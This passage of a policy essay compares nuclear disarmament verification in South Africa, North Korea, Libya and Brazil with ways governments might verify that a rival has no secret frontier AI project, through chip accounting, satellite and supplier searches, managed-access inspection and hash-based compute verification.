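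Outside estimates support the agency. Cochran estimates that South Africa produced about 660 kilograms of U-235. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2015) puts the figure at about 670. But Cochran's margin of error is nearly 50 kilograms, or two bombs' worth, so an estimate like his can't rule out a small hidden stock. The exact total was still classified in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). South African officials had argued against publishing it because all the uranium was in one place.

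### Missing papers

Checking the bombs was harder, because they no longer existed. Only one IAEA employee, the American weapons engineer Robert Kelley, had clearance to study their design. He describes the work in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). The team interviewed people who had worked on the program. It also compared the logbooks from each bomb's construction with handwritten lists of the parts that workers later removed, and matched the numbers on the surviving parts.

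Much of the evidence was gone. On March 17, 1993, a week before his speech, de Klerk ordered the destruction of the program's documents, and officials finished the day before he spoke. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000 and cites a wish to prevent a later government from rebuilding the bomb. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, or of how workers took apart the first bomb.

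The inspectors then helped to destroy most of the remaining records. Records that proved how South Africa had built its bombs could also have taught someone else to build one, so the IAEA recommended keeping them for three months in case of further questions and then destroying them. Inspectors and South African officials took truckloads of paper into the desert and burned them. The agency did not share its own detailed findings with any government, and it later lost most of the files. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year, and nobody can now repeat the investigation. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) is that nobody should destroy evidence before analyzing it thoroughly.

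The loss of the drawings mattered less than it might have, because the finding that South Africa had no bombs left rested mainly on accounting for its uranium. By Cochran's figures, a bomb of this simple type needs roughly 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Although South Africa could burn a drawing without leaving a trace, it could not have hidden a bomb without also falsifying years of the enrichment plant's operating records.

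### What the inspectors could not ask

South Africa promised in writing to give inspectors access to anyone, at any time and in any place, though Stumpf's version of the promise adds "within reason". Kelley reports that South Africa granted every request to visit a site, but that the two sides had agreed to exclude two subjects. Inspectors could not ask about the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the bombs, because the answers might have revealed ordinary military secrets soon after a war. They also could not investigate foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions.

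Kelley considers both limits reasonable and thinks they did not hinder the inspections. That is true of the search for hidden bombs, but the inspectors had no means of testing de Klerk's claim that no other country had supplied weapons technology or materials, although the ANC was asking for details. Ending the program also did not guarantee that its expertise stayed in South Africa. Kelley writes that in 1993 the Circle was making magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges. He thinks this may have helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Iran and Libya.

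### The meaning of "no indication"

The IAEA reported that it had found "no indication" of any remaining sensitive parts that South Africa had not made useless or converted to peaceful purposes. It never stated that South Africa had nothing left to hide. When the agency's head later accepted a ploughshare made from metal from one of the bombs, he called this wording "carefully drafted" and said that categorical statements were impossible in this kind of work (*Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*).

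Repeated searches can make a finding of "no indication" more reassuring. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is hiding a bomb, and each monthly inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding the bomb if it exists. After one inspection that finds nothing, the rival's estimate drops only to 28 percent. It drops to 16 percent after eight such inspections and 4 percent after 22. But if inspectors can see only the places the state chooses to show them, their chance of finding a hidden bomb may be zero, in which case the estimate stays at 30 percent no matter how many times they inspect.

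The IAEA first reached its strongest finding for South Africa in 2010, 19 years after inspections began. This finding, known as the broader conclusion, is that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency can draw it only for states that also accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, and South Africa did not have one until 2002. By June 2026 the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others that had accepted the same terms, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

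### North Korea's plutonium and an empty tunnel

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb material, from damaged reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. The IAEA took samples at the plant in Yongbyon. Some of the plutonium slowly decays into americium after separation, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said was left over from separating it. There had to be more plutonium than North Korea had declared, but the samples could not show whether the missing amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

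The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused. On March 12, 1993, twelve days before de Klerk's speech, it announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal. The refusal alone would have proved little, but the samples were evidence that its declaration was false.

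In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon that June. In October the two governments agreed instead that North Korea would freeze its plants there.

American intelligence agencies then began to suspect that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri contained a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. After months of talks, and while receiving large amounts of American food aid, North Korea let an American team inspect the site in May 1999. The team found an unfinished, largely empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither and was unsuitable for a reactor, though North Korea could adapt it with substantial changes. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new.

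The visits settled the suspicion about Kumchang-ri but could not show what might lie in tunnels the Americans had not noticed. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which requires no reactor, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a hall full of centrifuges.

### Libya's disclosure and its aftermath

On December 19, 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Both governments already knew a lot about Libya's purchases from Khan's network, and a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya had been intercepted two months earlier. But Kelley writes that Western intelligence agencies were surprised to learn that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a bomb. Two inspectors with the necessary clearances studied the drawings and then searched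 for any sign that Libya could build the bomb they described.

Foreign governments trusted Libya much less than South Africa. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection, while the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. The distrust was partly justified. Libya's nuclear disclosure proved accurate, but after its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, lost power in 2011, the new authorities reported chemical weapons that he had never declared.

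Libya's reward for nuclear disarmament was the end of most sanctions and, in 2006, full diplomatic relations with the United States. In March 2011, during an uprising against Gaddafi, the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing his forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country defenseless.

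The bombing of Libya began more than seven years after the disclosure, in response to a civil war, so the sequence of events does not show that disclosure led to the attack. A working nuclear weapon might have deterred it, but Libya had been far from having one. Still, other governments have reason to worry about the precedent. An honest disclosure may remove one motive for attack, but it cannot prevent the reassured governments from attacking later for another. The commitment problem therefore also affects the disclosing state, which permanently gives up its program in return for goodwill that may not last.

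### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa's political change made it plausible that the government was hiding nothing, even before inspectors had checked anything. The government was negotiating the end of white rule and no longer faced Cuban troops across the border, so it had little use for a hidden bomb. Iraq had no such change to point to in 2002, when Washington dismissed the country's accurate declaration. Libya changed its policy but kept the same ruler, and its foreign partners insisted on removing the equipment.

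Political change would not have been enough for the IAEA, which had to account for the uranium. Enriching uranium for such bombs is difficult and leaves tons of waste, but estimates based on the waste alone had a margin of error equal to 21 bombs. Inspectors could narrow that margin only because South Africa had kept records that nobody had required it to keep. A state that might one day want to prove its honesty should therefore preserve its operating records from the start, since records written later would be much less convincing.

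Open-ended access let the inspectors follow up anything that looked odd, including at places they had chosen themselves. North Korea, by contrast, offered access to only one site, Kumchang-ri, and only after long bargaining. South Africa's cooperation also had limits. Stumpf complained that foreign governments had pressed the country unnecessarily hard during the investigation, and that in other circumstances this might have derailed the process.

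South Africa could be this open because it had already destroyed its weapons and faced no likely attacker. The inspectors' findings gave no enemy a target worth bombing, but the government still refused to discuss the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. A state with a valuable program and a rival considering a strike would have to reveal information that was far more dangerous to disclose. It might also have less time, because the IAEA needed 21 months to conclude that all of South Africa's bomb uranium was accounted for, and a rival that expected to be defenseless against the state within a year might not wait that long.

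## Whether a state could show that it has no secret AI project

Inspectors could test South Africa's claim that it had kept no bombs because every bomb of that kind needed highly enriched uranium, and they could use operating records to estimate the most the country could have made. A similar test for AI needs something that every dangerous project must have and that few factories can produce. Advanced AI chips come closest. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it.

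Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. Chips also come in whole units with serial numbers, which makes them easier to count than uranium in badly measured waste. They use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

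Counting chips would be less informative than counting uranium in two ways. A state could finish a secret training run, hand over every chip for inspectors to count, and keep the model. It couldn't do the same with a uranium bomb, because the bomb contains the uranium. Also, no one knows how many chips a dangerous project needs, whereas inspectors knew roughly how much uranium goes into a simple bomb.

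### Tracing chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centers. Inspectors would first count the existing chips and install cameras to make sure none left a declared site. They would then track new chips as they leave the factories.

New chips could also help show where they are. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could use it to answer from a place where the chip isn't. The method also can't locate older chips that lack the necessary hardware.

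Those older chips are a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown. Further research could probably reduce the number without a known owner to about a million.

Chips may be unaccounted for even when their owner is known. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. At the company's sites, Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 would provide about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's whole Horinger campus. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

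Trade and company records sometimes show where chips went. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of purchasing documents that China's armed forces published, and concludes that those forces are acquiring advanced American chips. But an army would not publish purchasing documents for a project it wanted to hide.

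### Searching for buildings

If chips are missing, a rival can look for the building that houses them. It can use satellites without the other state's permission, but they work well only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs disappear as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that are unusual for so small a building | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least this size |
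| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Millions of businesses with similar power use |

The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single small study. Joshua Clymer built software to recognize data centers, and it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies with better images can probably find smaller sites.

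Infrared images can reveal heat from a building that has no visible cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining these images with inspections of suspect sites. A state could respond by putting its computers next to a steelworks or a power station, where a little extra heat would go unnoticed.

Electricity records could also help reveal a secret data center, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, so steady demand alone doesn't distinguish the two. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, enough to power about ten million H100-equivalents. A rival would also need the local utility's records, but a government could falsify them, and they would not show a site with its own generators.

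Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide sites, outsiders can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to conceal.

Arms negotiators faced a similar limit in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to detect underground nuclear tests, so the test ban treaty they signed that year did not cover those tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks that anyone designing limits on advanced AI should study the episode. A state could likewise invite others to confirm that it has no secret AI site above a certain size, but its rivals would have to take much more on trust if it claimed to have no small ones.

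Some large sites raise suspicions that satellite images cannot settle. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* describes a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, with signs of underground construction. The post argues that the complex would suit a hidden data center but offers no evidence of AI computing there. China would have to let foreigners search a military complex to disprove the idea.

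### Suppliers, staff and spies

A hidden data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and the companies that sell them keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using these records to look for hidden data centers. It also suggests comparing a declared data center with its design documents to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, because these methods have a strong precedent and can test many kinds of claim. They would be less useful against a small project, which has fewer employees who might talk. Inspectors could also ask where a country's best AI researchers have gone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that this meant a bomb project. A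 halt in publication would be a weaker clue now, since leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors get part of their information about undeclared sites from national intelligence agencies. A spy inside a secret AI project could expose it, however small it was. But intelligence agencies make mistakes, as they did about Iraq's weapons programs in 2003.

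### An illustrative chip balance

Inspectors could combine these sources in a chip balance, much as they did with South Africa's uranium. They would add up the chips a country has acquired and subtract those it has declared, scrapped or lost. The next table does this for an imaginary country, in H100-equivalents. The numbers are invented except for the number of smuggled chips, which is Epoch AI's estimate for China through 2025.

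| Source | Acquired | Declared and counted | Scrapped | Lost or broken | Unexplained | Possible undercount of chips acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 500,000 | 470,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Domestic production | 700,000 | 660,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 940,000 |
| Total | 1,860,000 | 1,730,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 60,000 | 1,090,000 |

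The last column shows how far too low each figure for acquired chips might be. Legal sellers keep good records, so the example assumes an error of 2 percent for legal purchases. It assumes 20 percent for domestic production, which outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The balance leaves 60,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. If chips run at 35 percent of their theoretical peak, as in the earlier examples, each H100-equivalent performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Leading developers seldom publish how much compute a training run used, so the next table assumes that a current frontier run uses as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 could supply in 90 days, or about 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

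| What the rival includes | Possible hidden stock | Operations in 90 days | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, worst case | 15,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1% |
| Legal imports and domestic production, worst case | 165,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 15% |
| All three sources, central estimate | 60,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5% |
| All three sources, worst case | 1,150,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 103% |

A country that bought all its chips legally could show that any hidden stock was tiny. If it had also smuggled chips, the same method couldn't rule out a hidden stock as large as Colossus 2. Counting the 600,000 smuggled chips it declared would prove that at least that many had arrived, but wouldn't show whether there were more.

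Epoch AI's range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming they are all true, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and about 3 million if they had found only 10 percent. Epoch AI narrows the range by discounting some of the allegations and also using evidence from dealers inside China.

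The worst case is less plausible than the table suggests, because 1.15 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.15 gigawatts. To keep each site to 10 megawatts, the country would need about 115 sites and fast connections between them. Chip accounting and satellite searches therefore reassure a rival more when used together. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one, so inspectors can't ignore small sites.

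An honest state may also want to leave smuggled chips off its list, because declaring them would help its rival find the suppliers. Inspectors in South Africa did not need to investigate foreign suppliers, but leaving suppliers out of a chip balance would leave the largest uncertainty unresolved.

Renting compute abroad makes the error larger, because the rented chips count toward another country's balance. Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents. A secret project that used a tenth of them would have another 100,000, enough to complete 9 percent of a frontier run in 90 days. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries have also been able to buy restricted chips, though it is unclear how many they bought, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research organization.

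### What a chip count cannot rule out

Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were doing. If the imaginary country secretly used its declared chips 5 percent of the time, it would gain as much compute as 86,500 chips provide, more than the unexplained 60,000. Inspectors would have to check the work itself, and *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026) points out that the technical tools for that are not yet ready.

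A state could also avoid the training run by stealing a finished model. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) described a study that had circulated in the White House and found weaknesses throughout the American industry. The state could run the stolen weights on ordinary declared machines, and an inspector who counted every chip in the country would find nothing wrong.

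Better algorithms help small projects most. With current algorithms, the 60,000 unexplained chips would take more than four and a half years to match the frontier training run. If new methods cut the compute needed to a quarter, the same chips would take about 14 months.

Small clusters can already match the training compute of some well-known models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, probably too small for satellites to recognize, could perform that many in 67 days. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need almost three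 years to reach the training limit.

No state could prove that it wasn't hiding a cluster that small. But R1 is far behind the models of late 2026, so a rival with much better AI would have little to fear from a secret copy. A small hidden project becomes alarming only if it finds a method that the large known projects have missed, or if those projects have stopped advancing.

### The odds and speed of detection

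In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China take joint control of new chips and inspect each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group estimates the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in data centers too large to hide and customer records lead to many of the rest. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the scenario, likewise estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that a state could declare.

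The remaining 1.5 percent may be a substantial amount of compute. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of that would be 300,000, more than a quarter of Colossus 2. But ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to only about an eighth of the world's compute, and 1.5 percent of that would be fewer than 40,000.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is reassuring, but it depends on the agreement, which puts new chips under joint control so that the hidden project could not easily grow. A state that only published its chip count would not give its rival this protection. Astral Codex Ten also accepts that the scheme would eventually fail, because once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide enough of them.

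Evidence from chip smuggling is less encouraging. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have discovered about 25 percent of smuggled chips, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It concerns shipments, and a large hidden data center would leave other traces as well. But smuggling is often discovered late. Epoch AI notes that catching a smuggler can expose earlier deals, and by then the chips may have been running for months.

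How long a rival would take to find a hidden project matters as much as its odds of ever finding it. Suppose a rival has a 25 percent chance of finding the project in any given year. It would have more than a 94 percent chance of finding it within ten years, but only a 7 percent chance of finding it during a 90-day training run. These odds would reassure a government that expected AI to change the balance of power over a decade, but not one that expected this to happen within months.

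As with nuclear inspections, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a secret project. A rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance of a secret project would lower its estimate to 8 percent if the search had an 80 percent chance of detecting one, but only to 24 percent if the search had a 25 percent chance.

### The United States and China compared

China would find it harder to account for all its chips. American officials can ask Nvidia what it sold to China legally, but they have to estimate what Huawei made and what smugglers delivered. Chinese whistleblowers and journalists would also take much greater risks than American ones. But China has less compute to hide. If Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is right and all of them went to one secret project, that project would have about 60 percent as much compute as Colossus 2. American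 officials could therefore be fairly confident that no secret Chinese project was larger than the biggest American ones, even if they could not be sure that none existed.

American chips are easier to trace because so much about them is already public. But the United States has so many that even a small percentage error would represent a large number of chips. In a balance covering 15 million H100-equivalents, a 1 percent error would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice the capacity of Horinger. Chinese officials would also have to rely on records from American companies and from TSMC, which is based in Taiwan.

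Beijing's greatest doubts would probably concern American data centers it already knows about. The US government could run a secret project without a hidden building by arranging to use part of a company's declared site, and the company might already have unreleased models far stronger than its public ones. A full chip count would therefore reassure Washington about China more than it would reassure Beijing about the United States.

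## Showing facts to inspectors or a neutral party instead of to the rival

To reassure a rival without making an attack easier, a state can let inspectors or a neutral party examine its AI program and tell the rival only their conclusion. The rival might learn that no large training run took place at a site in March, but not how the site gets its power or what its engineers were doing.

Under the rule used earlier, this can work even if the rival trusts the go-between less than its own people. In an earlier example, a clean report from inspectors who catch half of all cheats lowered a rival's estimate of the threat from 30 to 18 percent. If those inspectors also learned enough to lower the rival's threshold for attacking from 24 to 17 percent, the rival would still attack, because its estimate would be above the new threshold.

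Suppose a neutral party inspects instead, and the rival gives the inspectors' report only as much weight as a search with a 40 percent chance of success. The rival's estimate falls only to 20 percent. But the rival has learned nothing that helps it attack, so its threshold for attacking stays at 24 percent, above the estimate, and it holds back.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

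Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, in which the host may hide unrelated secrets but must still answer the inspector's question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out how this works when one member accuses another of cheating:

1. **Request.** The accuser names the site and its suspicion to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections. The organization's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
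2. **Perimeter.** If the host objects to the boundary that the accuser has drawn, it can propose another, which must contain the whole of the original area. While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors watch the exits for vehicles that might be carrying evidence away.
3. **Shrouding.** Inside, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
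4. **Sampling.** The host may limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present. The inspectors then learn nothing about the other substances in the sample.
5. **Another way to answer.** If the host has covered something or restricted access to it, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the thing has nothing to do with the suspicion.

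The last step keeps a host from using managed access to refuse inspection. For example, a host that won't open a tank because it contains a secret fuel might let the inspectors test residue from the valve for nerve agents only.

The method has been used for missiles as well as chemical weapons. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors managed access to missile bases and support facilities, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

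The chemical weapons inspection rules would be too slow for AI. A host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter. Traces of a nerve agent may survive that long, but an operator can delete computer files in seconds. At the rate assumed earlier, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a day and a half. Data center inspectors would therefore need records that somebody had secured before the accusation.

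No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A state may hold back because it lacks proof, fears a similar request in return or doesn't want to offend a powerful country. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University, notes that governments have tended not to use this right against a violator backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would remove some of the politics, but the parties would still have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual.

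### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. It put panels around the machines and said it was protecting its own technology. Under a compromise reached late that year, Brazil kept the centrifuges largely hidden but let inspectors see more of the pipes and connections around them and check the uranium going in and out.

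An invented example shows why this can be enough. A plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711 percent is U-235. It produces reactor fuel with 4 percent U-235 and leaves waste with 0.3 percent. All the U-235 must end up in either the fuel or the waste, so the plant should produce about 1,110 kilograms of fuel. If the operators secretly made one bomb's worth of 90 percent enriched uranium, the fuel output would fall short by roughly 670 kilograms. Inspectors could notice that by weighing and sampling the material, without seeing inside the centrifuges.

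The panels also made it harder for inspectors to judge how fast the plant could make bomb material if Brazil expelled them, or whether the design came from abroad, because they couldn't examine the machines. An inspector who checked an AI data center's past work but not its chips would have similar difficulty.

Brazil and Argentina had both run secret enrichment programs, and each had worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, alongside the IAEA. The inspectors work for the agency, not for their own governments. The two countries' presidents had already toured each other's enrichment plants by then, so ABACC made an existing reconciliation more durable rather than creating one between enemies.

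### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Warheads are a harder problem, because the measurements that would prove a warhead genuine also reveal its design. Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, describe a conflict between protecting each country's designs and letting the other country collect enough evidence.

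An information barrier is a partial solution. Engineers seal a radiation detector and a small computer in a box that takes detailed measurements but shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure the box doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure it doesn't always show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. But the inspector can't take apart a box that has measured a real warhead, because it might still contain secrets.

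Britain and Norway began working on these problems together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The exercise showed that a host could escort foreigners through sensitive buildings without giving away weapon secrets, and that seals and cameras could help inspectors track an object during dismantlement. But tracking an object doesn't prove that it was a real warhead to begin with.

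American laboratories have worked on comparing each warhead with a template that both sides already accept as genuine. The comparison can work without anyone recording the sensitive measurements. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check based on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host would secretly give each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every total to the same number.

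| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 550 | 850 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If all three are 1,000, the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape, but a total of 850 exposes a fake. A dishonest host could choose starting counts to suit the fake, so the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the template and which on the warhead. If a cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection each time, its chance of escaping five times in a row is about 3 percent.

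The method is harder to carry out with real equipment. Neutron counts vary by chance, and a genuine warhead slightly out of line could produce a wrong total. That total would raise a false alarm against an honest host and also reveal something about the warhead's design. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a day in September 2014 when specialists in detectors, cryptography and arms control worked through the proposal at Sandia National Laboratories.

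Later research has tried to collect less information. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system that counts neutrons at selected energies and never records a full spectrum, so there is less for an information barrier to hide. Other work measures how much information a check reveals. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) distinguishes between what any inspector would learn and what a particular inspector could learn by combining the result with earlier knowledge. The host can calculate the first amount without knowing anything about the inspector, but it is only a minimum. A government opening an AI site has the same difficulty, since it doesn't know what its rival's spies have already found out.

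### An AI data center, from claim to verdict

The most detailed plan for a similar check on AI comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from June 2026, proposes a system for two governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Nobody has built the whole system.

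The plan depends on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from files. Nobody can work backward from a hash to the file, but any change to the file changes the hash. A host that hands over a hash today therefore can't substitute a different file next month.

| Stage | What happens in the data center | What leaves the building |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Devices on the network cables calculate hashes of all the traffic | The hashes |
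| Declaration | The host stores the traffic and logs what work each group of hashes represents | Labels from the log, if the host agrees |
| Challenge | The inspecting side picks hashes at random, and the host produces the data behind them | Nothing |
| Test | Two isolated computers, one built by each side, check the data against the hashes, run the work again and compare it with the agreed rules | Nothing |
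| Verdict | The two computers compare their answers | The challenged hashes, and a pointer to any suspicious ones |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for the network device. Neither side has to trust the other's machines, because each can watch what the other's machines send. The device belongs to the inspecting side, so the host might suspect it of smuggling out secrets. A glass splitter therefore copies the device's output to the host, which calculates the same hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The host's equipment then converts the light signal into electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The two sides only have to examine simple parts together, such as splitters and one-way cables.

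Rerunning a computation to check it proves little if an honest rerun gives a slightly different answer, as often happens when thousands of processors add rounded numbers in varying order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that current software can reproduce a model's answers exactly if the checker knows a specific list of settings.

Inspectors can catch large violations by checking a small random sample. Suppose the host disguises a forbidden training run as 50,000 ordinary jobs and the inspectors test one job in 10,000. They would have a more than 99 percent chance of testing at least one of the disguised jobs. If only one job breaks the rules, the chance that they test it is one in 10,000. Sampling still suits a rival worried about a decisive strategic advantage, because it would mostly care about large violations.

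False alarms are a more serious difficulty. If the inspectors test a million jobs a day and one honest job in a million produces a mismatch, they will find about one apparent violation a day. Cankaya would treat missing data as a failure by the host, but a mismatch after a repeat run would only start an investigation, because the cause could be a lie or a fault. If the two computers disagree, no verdict leaves the building, although the inspecting side would still learn something from the failure itself. The two governments would therefore need to agree on how many failures to tolerate and what an investigation may examine. Cankaya leaves the second question open, although it is the more likely of the two to cause a crisis.

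The plan protects model weights, computer code and customers' data, which are mainly of interest to competitors, but it does less to protect information useful to an attacker. It requires people to guard the perimeter, watch who enters and inspect the cables, and they would learn the building's layout, its security arrangements and probably where its power comes in. To limit what they learn, the host could cover equipment unrelated to the check and restrict which inspectors enter which rooms, an approach suggested by the chemical weapons rules.

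Cankaya aims for a system built from existing parts that adds less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, to a data center's cost. He thinks it should take weeks or months to deploy. In a reply to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the online version of the draft, one reader argues that an early system doesn't have to establish for certain what each job was, as long as it finds enough to raise a warning.

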